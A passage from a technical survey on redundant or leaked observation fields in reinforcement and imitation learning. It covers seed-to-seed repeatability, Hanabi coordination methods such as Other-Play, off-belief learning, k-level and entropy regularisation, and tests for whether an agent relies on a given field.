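| Viewpoint or background, one per task | The instruction determines it | Exactly redundant | Imitation |
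| Group identifier in *BAITBENCH* | It reveals an offset that the features don't | Leaked | The agent wrote a program that fits the data |

Pong is the closest parallel to a redundant observation field. Its agents learned by reinforcement learning, and some received the opponent's position as a named input. The researchers both broke the link between that position and the ball and trained agents without the input. A field can also cause harm while remaining accurate, as in LazyEnemy, where the agent still sees exactly where the opponent is.

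The Sonic timer resembles the timestep that some StarCraft policies rely on, but it isn't redundant for an agent without memory, because it adds information. The prompt cues give the cleanest comparison because the researchers changed the cue and kept the question the same. However, that evidence comes from one model, with one seed per condition.

The robot results show that a network may follow a redundant input even when the instruction is available, but they are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. A policy that only copies demonstrations is not trained on the consequences of its own choices, and it can pick up shortcuts from the demonstrator's behaviour, such as repeating the previous action. A reinforcement learning agent has a chance to correct a shortcut that fails during training. The Pong agents had no such chance, because the opponent's paddle almost always tracked the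 ball.

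## Does removing a field make training more stable and repeatable?

Removing a field sometimes raises and sometimes lowers an agent's score, and few researchers have checked whether removal makes separate runs behave alike. The Hanabi report on the last-action field does not settle this either, because "stable" training can mean at least three things.

### Three kinds of stability

Learning is smooth when the score rises steadily during a run. Scores are repeatable when different seeds reach similar results, and behaviour is repeatable when agents from different seeds make similar choices in the same situation.

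In an invented game, an agent scores 1 for opening the door that hides a prize. During training, it sees an arrow and a lamp that always both mark that door. The table shows two seeds for each of two training methods, followed by a test in which the arrow marks the left door and the lamp marks the right.

| Method and seed | Average score at four points in training | Door chosen in the test |
|---|---|---|
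| P, seed 1 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | Left |
| P, seed 2 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | Right |
| Q, seed 1 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.6, 1.0 | Left |
| Q, seed 2 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 1.0 | Left |

Method P learns smoothly and both its runs end at 1, but its two agents do opposite things when the cues disagree. Method Q's agents behave alike even though they learn erratically.

Deleting the lamp would make both of P's agents follow the arrow. But if each run picks one of k such cues at random, two runs rely on the same cue with probability 1/k. Deleting one of three cues therefore raises that probability only from ⅓ to ½. Deletion can't help when the ambiguity lies in a code, as in the flag game.

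*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes separate measures of smoothness within a run and repeatability across runs. One smoothness measure uses drawdown, how far a score has fallen below the run's best so far. The largest drawdown is 0.3 in both Q runs and zero in both P runs. The measures of repeatability are the range that covers the middle half of the runs' scores and the average score of the worst runs. In the paper's experiments, the algorithms with the best median scores were not always the most reliable.

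All these measures use only scores, so P's two agents would score the same on them. Some research, such as *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019), aims only to make each run steadier, not to make runs with different seeds more similar.

### A thousand agents in a maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find an object in a maze. In the main experiments the object was a yellow line. They tested the agents in mazes containing two different objects, such as a green line and a yellow gem, and recorded which one each agent reached first.

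The first 100 agents differed only in their seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. All were tested on the same 1,000 mazes. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line while others still preferred the gem. Most agents remained competent whichever object they chose.

The researchers trace this to how software encodes colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in both of those grids, and an agent can learn to find it through either. The researchers suggest that agents relying on the green grid go to the green line, while agents relying on the red grid go to the gem.

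To check, they trained another 100 agents in mazes with a plain black background and offered them a red line and a green line. Many agents had no strong preference, and the rest split roughly evenly between the two colours. The choice between red and green explained 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the colour grid accounts for much but not all of the behaviour.

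The yellow line looks the same in the red and green grids, so the two versions are much like a feature and its equal-sized copy. With such a pair, the starting weights determine how much a learner uses each one. The experiment is good evidence that interchangeable cues make behaviour hard to repeat. It doesn't show that deleting a cue would fix this, because every agent received all three grids.

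Some behaviours were very rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, which appears in all three grids. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

### Why a few runs can mislead

Most studies of field removal use far fewer than 20 seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 on each of eight tasks to see how much the number of seeds matters. Averaged over the tasks, the uncertainty interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree closely, but the next 17 gave different results.

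Behaviour can vary between runs as much as scores do. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured one behavioural effect in three runs that differed only in seed, and got +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The differences between runs were larger than the difference between the two reward schemes it compared.

If a training problem affects 30% of seeds, the probability that none of three runs has the problem is 0.7³, or about 34%. It takes nine runs to bring this probability below 5%. An engineer who deletes a harmless field and then sees three good runs could easily credit the deletion with fixing the problem.

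### Imitators that copy the previous action

Much of the evidence that removing a field can help comes from imitation learning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained to copy the driver may learn to brake only when the light is on. Covering the dashboard removes this cue, so the network has to rely on the view of the road.

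The experiments testing this idea used two control tasks and three Atari games. Some policies received the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a small symbol on the screen. The other policies received random noise instead in the control tasks and the ordinary screen in the Atari games. Both groups predicted the expert's choices in unseen demonstrations almost perfectly.

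The difference appeared when the policies chose the actions themselves. The scores of policies without the previous action as an input approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the policies with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a driving simulator. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the policy without them.

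*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) explains why imitation learners tend to copy the previous action. Suppose a 100-step demonstration shows a driver waiting at a red light and then accelerating. Repeating the previous action is correct on 98 of the 99 steps that have one, but a car that follows this rule from a standstill never moves.

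Deleting the previous action from the input may not prevent this, because a network can often work it out from two successive observations. Deleting the older observation does prevent it, but also hides how fast things are moving. Wen and colleagues tried both versions on six simulated robots, showing the policies joint positions but no speeds. These are the average rewards over five seeds, with standard deviations:

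| Robot | Current observation only | Last two observations | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 ± 148 | 1750 ± 146 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 ± 40 | 293 ± 83 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 ± 58 | 565 ± 80 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 ± 5 | −64 ± 4 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 ± 86 | 592 ± 124 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 ± 36 | 820 ± 60 | 1336 |

The older observation raised the average score for five of the six robots, even though copying kept the policies well below the expert. Without that observation, scores varied less between seeds for Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2D and HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah's scores were similar because every run did badly, so the greater repeatability was no benefit there.

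There is still no general fix. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) points out that each known case has needed its own fix, apart from the resource-intensive option of asking the expert for corrections during training. None of the case-specific fixes has been shown to work on another case.

### Robots without a sense of position

Recent controlled studies have looked at robot state, meaning a robot arm's measured joint angles and hand position. Cameras often show the arm, so this input is approximately redundant. The policies in these studies also learned by imitation.

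Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained a robot to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. A policy that received the robot's state as input succeeded in all 30 trials at that height but in none of 60 trials at 72 cm and 90 cm. A policy without that input, and with wide-angle cameras on the wrist, succeeded in all 30 trials at 80 cm and in 59 of 60 at the other two heights. The policy that received the robot's state had apparently memorised movements tied to particular positions.

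This worked only when the policy gave its commands as movements relative to the hand's current position. With three other command formats, policies without robot state still failed every trial at the new heights.

Depending on a field is different from needing it. Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ViewPACT*, separated the two by comparing policies whose robot state they set to zero after training with policies they trained without it from the start. They used a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO. These are the average success rates:

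| Policy | With robot state | State zeroed after training | Trained without state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 64.6% | 19.3% | 67.8% |
| DP-UNet | 65.1% | 1.6% | 50.5% |
| DP-DiT | 52.7% | 0.9% | 45.0% |

ACT relied heavily on robot state when trained with it, but performed slightly better when trained without it. The other two recovered most, but not all, of their performance after retraining. A version of DP-DiT that used DINO, a pretrained vision network, lost only 0.6 points when trained without robot state. Removing a field may hurt performance less when the rest of the network can easily extract the same information.

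Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, found a small benefit from keeping robot state. They trained one kind of policy on 45 kitchen tasks, either without robot state or with it supplied in one of five ways. The policy without it succeeded 54.6% of the time, and the five with it did 1.1 to 3.1 percentage points better. Only the largest gain had a 95% interval that excluded zero. The intervals account for the choice of tasks but not the training seed, so retraining with different seeds could change the ranking.

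*SLA* (2026) compared removing robot state entirely with hiding it in a random share of the training examples. Average success over 50 simulated tasks was 38.1% when the policy always saw robot state and 56.7% when it never did. Success was 79.2% when robot state was hidden in 25% of examples, 53.9% at 50%, and 61.9% at 75%. Chance differences between runs could explain part of this uneven pattern.

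Accuracy on recorded demonstrations is a poor basis for deciding whether to remove a field. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a policy without robot state that followed recorded LIBERO demonstrations about as closely as the full policy but failed when it controlled the robot. By contrast, Zhao, Lu and colleagues trained a different policy on LIBERO that succeeded 94.5% of the time without robot state and 93.8% with it.

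All these robot studies compare success rates, which show whether a policy can work without a field but not whether removing it would make separate runs behave more alike.

### A mask that revealed hidden enemies

Designers may also remove a field because it spoils the task. In SMACv2, a set of StarCraft battles, each agent controls one unit and receives a mask of available actions. The mask allows an attack only if the enemy is within shooting range.

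Ellis and colleagues created a harder variant in which agents must share information about enemies. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it normally. Each teammate then has a probability p of being able to see that enemy, and otherwise can't see it for the rest of the battle. The researchers recommend p = 0.

The mask undermined this design because it showed agents which enemies they could attack. Ellis and colleagues removed it from this variant only, so an invalid attack does nothing. With the mask in place, results at p = 0 and p = 1 had differed little. The researchers suggest that agents had learned to favour attacks heavily because the mask would block any that were out of range.

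The difference grew once the researchers removed the mask and gave the team six units against five enemies. Agents came close to solving some battles at p = 1 but struggled at p = 0. Removing the mask therefore made the hidden information matter, as intended. The researchers did not address whether it also made separate runs more alike.

### A field that helps during training

Hanabi also provides an example of adding a field. During training, agents sometimes make random moves to discover better ones, so their partners can't tell a deliberate hint from a random one.

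*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2020) adds a field during training that shows the partner's greedy action, the move it currently rates best. The agent also sees the move the partner actually makes, which may differ.

In the two-card game, suppose the sender follows code A but chooses a colour at random 20% of the time. After a red hint, the left card is playable with probability 0.9. If the receiver also sees that the sender's greedy action was "red", the probability rises to 1.

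After training, the agent stops making random moves, so it always takes the greedy action. It can then fill the extra field, which carried additional information during training, with an exact copy of its last action.

Hu and Foerster trained 13 seeds for each version. These are the average Hanabi scores in self-play, with standard errors:

| Players | Without the greedy action | With the greedy action |
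|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.83 ± 0.03 | 23.87 ± 0.03 |
| 3 | 23.71 ± 0.06 | 23.69 ± 0.05 |
| 4 | 23.03 ± 0.15 | 23.27 ± 0.16 |
| 5 | 21.18 ± 0.12 | 22.06 ± 0.23 |

Only the five-player gain is large compared with the uncertainty. In the five-player game, the field raised the average score but made scores less repeatable. The standard deviation between runs, estimated from the standard errors, was about 0.4 without the field and 0.8 with it.

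Cross-play shows that self-play scores are a poor guide to behaviour. The 12 agents that Hu and colleagues trained with this method for *Other-Play* averaged 23.97 in self-play but 2.52 in cross-play. When the agents also learned to predict whether cards were playable, they scored 24.09 in self-play and 17.65 in cross-play.

Hu and colleagues don't report a matching cross-play score for agents trained without the greedy action, so it isn't clear whether the extra field made the agents' conventions more compatible or less.

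### The costs of removal

An agent without memory can lose information it has no other way to get, as the robots did when they saw only their current joint positions. Even an agent with memory may benefit from a direct record of its past. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) trained robots on nine tasks and varied what their memory contained:

| Contents of the memory | Average success |
|---|---|
| Images | 60.6% |
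| Images and robot state | 60.9% |
| Images and past actions | 68.4% |
| Images, past actions and robot state | 72.7% |

Past actions helped here, although they misled the imitators in earlier studies. Adding robot state gained only 0.3 points when it was combined with images alone, but 4.3 points when the memory also held past actions. Someone who tested robot state only alongside images might have discarded a useful field.

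Removing every trace of a field can also remove useful information. Wen and colleagues trained one network to discard all information about the previous action, and another to keep the information that the previous action shared with the next one. On Hopper, the first network's error in predicting the next action was about 50% larger than the second's.

Removing a field may slow learning because the network has to work out what the field used to supply. In Cartpole, for example, helpful messages sped learning up. But removal can also make learning faster. Zhao, Lu and colleagues moved a shirt-folding policy to a new robot whose position readings used a different reference frame. After 5,000 steps of further training, the policy succeeded 70% of the time without robot state and 33% with it.

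After a field is removed, the agent may rely on another input that is just as fragile. The Sonic agents could still follow the clouds after researchers covered the scoreboard. In the pen task, the policy without robot state still received an overhead camera image, which changed with the height of the table. At a table height of 100 cm, the policy failed every trial with that camera and succeeded in every trial without it.

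## What works instead of removing the field?

A designer can also leave the observation intact and change the training so that agents gain nothing from an arbitrary code. Four such methods have raised cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi to about 22 points or more, compared with 2.52 for earlier self-play agents. Agents in at least two of them could still see the last-action field.

### Relabelling the colours for one partner

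Hu and colleagues based Other-Play on the fact that Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable. It changes ordinary self-play in three steps:

1. Before each game, pick one of the 120 ways to shuffle the colours.
2. Translate everything one player sees into the shuffled colours, including its last-action field, and translate its own hints back.
3. Play the game and update the agents as usual.

A hint still gives true information about the cards, because the shuffle changes the card and the hint together. But a code such as "red means play your second card" fails when the partner sees the hint as blue. In the two-card game, where the sender and receiver follow code A with probabilities s and r, swapping the receiver's colours in half the games gives

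expected score = ½[sr + (1 − s)(1 − r)] + ½[s(1 − r) + (1 − s)r] = ½.

The score no longer depends on s or r, so neither agent gains by favoring a code, even though the receiver sees every hint.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents for each of four versions, with and without an extra task of predicting which cards are playable. Self-play scores were all about 24, but cross-play scores varied widely:

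| Training | Cross-play without relabelling | Cross-play with relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 2.52 | 15.32 |
| With the prediction task | 17.65 | 22.07 |

The best agent trained with both relabelling and the prediction task also averaged 15.75 points with 20 human players, compared with 9.15 for the earlier self-play agent.

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it can't prevent agents from using codes that still work when those symmetries are applied. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. Relabelling also can't settle whether agents signal by colour or by rank, because swapping colours with ranks would change the game. According to *Off-Belief Learning*, one of the 12 original runs produced a colour-based agent instead of the usual rank-based one.

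### Ignoring why the partner moved

Off-belief learning removes the assumption about the partner's policy that gives an arbitrary code its meaning. The steps are:

1. Choose a fixed policy π₀, usually one that picks legal moves at random.
2. Let π₀ play many games, and train a belief network on them to guess a player's hidden cards from what that player has observed.
3. Train a new policy π₁. At each turn, draw a possible hand from the belief network, simulate the agent's move and its partner's reply from that imagined position, and learn from the result.
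4. To add another level, use π₁ as the fixed policy and repeat.

A random player is equally likely to hint "red" whichever card is playable. In the two-card game, the playable card is therefore on the left in half of the imagined positions after a red hint and on the right in the other half. The receiver learns nothing from the colour, so the sender has no reason to encode anything in it.

*Off-Belief Learning* proves that each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁, given a fixed amount of randomness in how the agent chooses between moves. The proof works backwards from the last turn, where the value of each move depends only on the rules and on beliefs derived from π₀. Those values determine the policy for the last turn, which determines the value of each move one turn earlier, and so on. The proof assumes that players take turns, so games with simultaneous moves need an artificial order.

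In Hanabi, five seeds gave these averages:

| Level | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

The method needs a simulator that can start from any imagined position, which a physical robot can't provide. The researchers also warn against the simpler alternative of giving ordinary agents the grounded beliefs as an extra input, because the agents would still develop conventions and the input would lose its original meaning. Adding useful information to an observation is therefore no more certain to prevent codes than removing a problematic field.

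### Training all the levels at once

K-level training also starts with a random player. Level 1 learns to play well with the random player, level 2 with level 1, and so on. In the sequential version, each level trains for 24 hours and then stops changing before the next one starts. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* introduced a synchronous version:

1. Start all five levels together, each on its own machine.
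2. Train each level with the current copy of the level below.
3. After every 50 updates, send each level's new weights to a central server and fetch the latest weights of its partner.
4. Stop all the levels after 24 hours.

An agent that trains with a partner whose training is finished can learn that partner's quirks. For example, a level-1 agent might happen to hint red slightly more often when its partner's newest card is playable, and a level-2 agent could turn this accidental pattern into a code. In synchronous training, the pattern may disappear before the level-2 agent can learn to use it.

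Cui and colleagues checked this by training a network to guess hidden cards from level 1's moves. Its average error (cross-entropy) was 1.58 for the finished level-1 policy and 1.70 for a mixture of snapshots from throughout training, so the mixture's moves gave less information about the cards.

The table compares level-5 agents from the two versions. "Lost games" are those in which the team lost all its lives.

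| Measure | Sequential | Synchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 16.97 | 22.29 |
| Cross-play | 17.17 | 22.14 |
| Score with level 4 from the same run | 22.77 | 23.47 |
| Score with level 4 from other runs | 17.04 | 23.16 |
| Lost games with level 4 from the same run | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Lost games with level 4 from other runs | 19.8 ± 18.0% | 0.6 ± 0.3% |

The sequential agents' scores drop by more than five points when the level-4 partner comes from another run, which suggests that they may have private codes even though their average self-play and cross-play scores are almost equal. The scores are better evidence of the difference than the rate of lost games, which has a very large margin of error.

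K-level training needs neither known symmetries nor imagined positions. The version with a final agent that trains with all the levels scores 23.40 in self-play and 23.29 in cross-play. However, the starting point can rule out good strategies. *Off-Belief Learning* used the pet game to test a closely related method, in which each level trains with all the levels below it. Level 1 could not rely on a random partner to name an animal the partner had seen, so it learned to leave the game for a small reward. Higher levels then learned arbitrary light-bulb codes and never learned to remove the barrier.

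### Rewarding unpredictable choices

Entropy measures how unpredictable an agent's choice is. If the agent chooses each action a with probability p(a), its entropy is −Σ p(a) log p(a). This is zero when it always chooses the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. PPO usually adds a small entropy bonus, multiplied by a coefficient α, to keep agents exploring. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that a larger coefficient can make separately trained agents compatible:

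1. Train agents in ordinary self-play with several values of α, using several seeds for each.
2. After training, make every agent always take its most probable action.
3. Keep the value of α that gives the best cross-play.

Their first example is a game in which two players choose one of three actions at the same time and share this payoff:

| | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 | Partner chooses 3 |
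|---|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Player chooses 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player chooses 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play agents learn either to both choose action 1 or to both choose action 2, and they score 2. When partners come from runs with opposite conventions, they score −2. If the runs split evenly between the two conventions, the average score is 0. Action 3 always earns 1, so it is the best choice for agents that haven't trained together.

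Suppose the partner chooses actions 1 and 2 with probability p each, and action 3 otherwise. Choosing 1 or 2 is then worth 2p − 2p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − 2p, which is less than 1. As long as neither player favours a convention, both do best with action 3. But if the partner's probabilities for actions 1 and 2 shift to p + d and p − d, action 1 is worth 8d more than action 2. The player then leans towards action 1 too, which can make the partner favour it even more.

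The entropy bonus counteracts this. Training settles where the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference in their values divided by α. A player whose partner has a small lean d therefore develops a lean of about

4pd/α.

If α is greater than 4p, each lean is smaller than the one that caused it, so both die out. In this game, that happens when α exceeds about 1.10, where p is about 0.27. In experiments by Forkel and colleagues, agents stopped splitting between the conventions at some α between 1.0 and 1.2.

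At that threshold, the trained agents still choose action 3 only 45% of the time and average about 0.7 points. Making them always take their most probable action raises the score to 1 in both self-play and cross-play.

### What the theorem guarantees

Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for α above which training reaches the same policy from any starting point. That policy treats interchangeable parts of the game alike.

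The proof starts from an extremely large α, where only entropy matters and the only stable policy is to choose at random. As α falls slightly, the stable policy changes smoothly and remains the only one. Any relabelling that leaves the game unchanged must turn a stable policy into a stable policy, so it must leave the only stable policy unchanged.

The theorem covers agents that store separate probabilities for every possible history and follow the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered noisy steps of ordinary size, but the researchers withdrew that claim after finding an error in its proof. They still believe the claim is true.

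The theorem applies when each choice earns a bonus only for its own unpredictability, as in PPO. Some other methods also reward an agent for reaching situations where later choices will be unpredictable. If scoring 2 in the three-action game led to an extra round with ten pointless options, these methods would give agents an added incentive to agree on action 1 or action 2, and raising α would strengthen that incentive.

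The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the shared policy is good. Forkel and colleagues tested a version of the pet game in which removing the barrier deducts 8 points and leaving the game earns 1. Removing the barrier yields 10 − 8 = 2 points, but only if the partner names the animal reliably. Enough entropy to prevent light-bulb codes made the partner too unreliable, so the first player learned to leave.

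### Near-perfect cross-play in Hanabi

In Hanabi, a modest increase in α was enough. The table compares PPO agents trained with α = 0.01 to agents trained with α = 0.05 (two to four players) or α = 0.08 (five players). Each average is over four seeds, or five in the five-player game.

| Players | Self-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Self-play, higher α | Cross-play, higher α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
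| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the higher α lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the cross-play score by nine points. The researchers trained new seeds after choosing α, so the two-player result doesn't simply reflect a lucky set of runs. A network that separates public from private information, like the one behind Color Bot, scored 24.46 in two-player cross-play and 23.59 with five players.

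The result also depends on a PPO setting called λ, which controls how much the agent relies on a second network's predictions of future reward. These predictions can accidentally bias the agent toward one convention. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.9, two-player agents scored 24.47 in self-play and 24.48 in cross-play. With λ = 0.8, they scored 24.51 in self-play and 16.18 in cross-play. Anyone choosing between these values by self-play score would have picked 0.8, despite its much lower cross-play score.

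Scores at low entropy vary so much that results from four seeds can be misleading. In a second experiment with α = 0.01 and λ = 0.9, cross-play averaged 22.78 instead of 15.45. Self-play averaged 24.18 instead of 24.51, a difference larger than the reported errors, so something besides the seeds may have changed. Raising α could therefore improve cross-play by much less than nine points, though all the results at α = 0.05 and λ = 0.9 are close to 24.5.

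### Could the agents still see the last action?

Off-belief learning can work with the last-action field visible. *Off-Belief Learning* hid the field only to produce Color Bot, according to its appendix, so the field was visible when its off-belief agents reached 23.76 in cross-play and its Other-Play agents reached 21.77. Cui and colleagues also mention masking only for Color Bot, which suggests that their k-level agents saw the field too.

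The high-entropy agents very probably saw the last action. Forkel and colleagues don't list each input, but they describe a player's public observation as everything except the players' hands, and they report no masking. Their Hanabi environment comes from *JaxMARL* (2023), a library for training teams of agents. Including the last action is normal in this research area. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists it among the things every player observes, and the encoding in *Field-Time Transformers* (2026) also contains it.

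The last-action field alone therefore doesn't force agents into incompatible conventions. As Cui and colleagues suspected, it may still make such conventions more likely when nothing else in training prevents them. None of these papers compares agents trained by the same method with and without the field, so they can't show how large that effect is.

Memory also seems to matter. Forkel and colleagues found that agents without memory needed a much higher α before separate runs became compatible. They suggest that these agents depend on very specialised conventions because they see only the current observation.

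In the cooking game Overcooked, the same researchers added a timestep field to the agents' observations because the agents otherwise couldn't tell when a game would end. Cross-play still approached self-play as α increased, and in some kitchens it kept improving up to α = 0.5. Earlier Overcooked studies had used at most 0.1.

### Why success in Hanabi may not carry over

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) tests three of the methods on a different card game. In Yōkai, players sort face-down cards into groups of the same colour. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one, and reveals or places a hint. A hint may show several colours and doesn't have to be true. Players score more by ending the game early, but only if the cards are already sorted.

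These are the average scores for two players and nine cards, with 12 seeds per method. The agents had a memory aid that showed them every card they had already looked at.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

Five people who played 25 games without the memory aid averaged 5.7. The methods also rank differently than in Hanabi, where, of the three, high entropy did best and Other-Play did worst.

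The ordinary agents already used α = 0.05, the value that worked well in Hanabi. The high-entropy agents used 0.07 and a lower λ, which helped but left a large gap. Forkel and colleagues found that the gap in Yōkai closes only when α is so high that the agents can barely learn. Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that, with three players, high-entropy agents scored 0.9 in both self-play and cross-play. The scores matched because every run had learned the same poor strategy of ending the game at once, which won about 3% of the time.

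Other-Play's success depended on which symmetries the researchers supplied. A Yōkai layout can be rotated as well as recoloured. Agents trained with shuffled colours alone scored 7.6 in self-play but only 2.1 in cross-play. Agents trained with rotations alone scored 4.8 in cross-play, the same as agents trained with both. Reusing only the colour shuffle from Hanabi would therefore have left out the more useful symmetry.

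Off-belief learning performed worse and required more computation. Because hints can be false, the belief network has less reliable evidence about the hidden cards. Each turn also has several stages, so each simulated exchange takes eight steps instead of the two in two-player Hanabi.

### Comparison with removing the field

The two-player Hanabi scores below come from projects with different networks and amounts of training, so small differences between methods mean little. For example, Hu and colleagues' level-5 agents scored only 6.14 in cross-play with sequential k-level training in 2020, while Cui and colleagues later achieved 17.17.

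| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | What it needs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | The game's symmetries | Codes that treat all colours alike |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | A simulator that can start from imagined positions | Hidden states that are hard to infer |
| Synchronous k-level, level 5 | 22.29 | 22.14 | Several machines training together | Partners with unfamiliar conventions |
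| High entropy | 24.48 | 24.45 | Cross-play tests at several values of α | Strategies that need a reliable partner |
| Masking the last-action field | Not reported | Not reported | Knowing which field to mask | Codes that agents read from other inputs |

Masking is the easiest to set up, though agents may take longer to learn without the field. Other-Play adds only a shuffle to each game. High-entropy training is simple but takes many runs. One two-player seed needs more than 40 hours on one graphics processor, so testing ten values of α with four seeds each takes over 1,600 hours. Forkel and colleagues needed more than 240 hours per seed for six levels of off-belief learning, which scored 24.35 in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play.

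Unlike masking, the other methods can work when the designer doesn't know which input carries the code. They also act on every input, so agents can't avoid them by moving the code from the last-action field to the token counts.

These methods make partners more compatible, but they don't stop an agent from depending on a field that will later change or disappear. If the field will be missing at deployment, the agent has to learn to play without it.

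## How can one test whether an agent relies on a field?

Some tests need only a recording of what an agent saw and did, while others need many new training runs. The tests also measure different things, because an agent may never use a redundant field, or may depend heavily on a field that it could have learned to do without.

### Predicting the field from the other inputs

The easiest test checks whether the field is redundant. An engineer records many episodes and trains two models to predict the field. One model uses the agent's other current inputs, and the other also uses their history and the agent's past actions. The engineer tests how well both models predict the field on new episodes.

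For the warehouse robot, the first model should predict the distance to the shelf almost perfectly. Only the second model can predict the number of steps so far. Neither should be able to predict the layout number, at least until the robot finds the misplaced box.

If the field has discrete values, a natural measure of error is the average log loss, the mean of −log q(f | x), where q is the probability that the model gives to the field's true value. On a large enough test set,

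average log loss ≥ H(f | x).

The right-hand side is zero for an exactly redundant field, so a loss near zero shows that the field is close to redundant. A high loss may mean that the field adds information or that the model is too weak to find the relation.

The result also depends on which policy produced the recorded episodes. In the Watch the Time maze, the timestep corresponds to the location only while the agent keeps to its schedule. Repeating the test on episodes with random actions would reveal this, because the prediction error would rise.

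A model used to measure a field's redundancy should use only information available to the agent. Color Bot's memory never received the partner's hand, so a model that compared the partner's old and new hands would overstate how redundant the last-action field was for that agent.

For a suspected leak, the engineer can instead try to predict the hidden quantity, such as the location of the misplaced box, with and without the field. If the prediction is much better with the field, the field reveals something that the rest of the observation doesn't.

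### Why recorded actions aren't enough

An engineer might next measure how strongly the recorded actions depend on the field. Conditional mutual information does this while allowing for the other inputs:

I(f; a | x) = H(f | x) − H(f | x, a).

The conditional mutual information I(a; f | x) measures how much the action a reveals about the field f to someone who already knows the other inputs x. It can never exceed the conditional entropy H(f | x), so it is zero for an exactly redundant field, even if the policy reads only that field. The unconditional mutual information I(a; f) doesn't solve the problem, because it can be high even when the policy ignores the field, if the field and the action both depend on x.

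No other statistic computed from the recordings can solve this problem. In the earlier example of a linear learner that sees a feature x and its copy 3x, a learner with weights (0.1, 0.3) takes most of its prediction from the copy, while one with weights (1, 0) ignores the copy. As long as the copy is accurate, the two learners make identical predictions, so their recordings are identical too.

Dependence measures are more useful when the inputs aren't exact copies, but they still don't show which inputs an agent needs. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 37 cooperative tasks and measured how much an agent's history revealed about its action beyond the current observation. They found some dependence on history in every task, but agents with memory reliably outscored agents without it in only 16.

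Such estimates are rarely exactly zero, even for unrelated quantities, because the data are finite. The researchers shuffled each agent's actions within an episode, recalculated the measure, and counted a dependence as real if the original value exceeded the shuffled average. This test is lenient, since an unrelated quantity would pass by chance about half the time. They caution that their measures capture statistical dependence rather than cause and effect.

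### Saliency maps as leads

Saliency maps go a step further by altering the input slightly. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the current frame and measure how much the network's output changes. Let u(I) be the list of scores that the network gives to the possible actions after the frames I, and let I′ be the same frames with the patch blurred in the latest one. The saliency of the patch is

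S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²,

half the sum of the squared changes in the scores.

To test whether saliency maps can reveal reliance on a leaked field, the researchers added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games, showing the move that an expert agent considered best. One group of agents learned to imitate the expert with these hints, while a control group received random values in the same pixels. All the agents scored at least as well as a human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by watching them play. Saliency maps showed that the first group responded strongly to the hint pixels and the control group did not.

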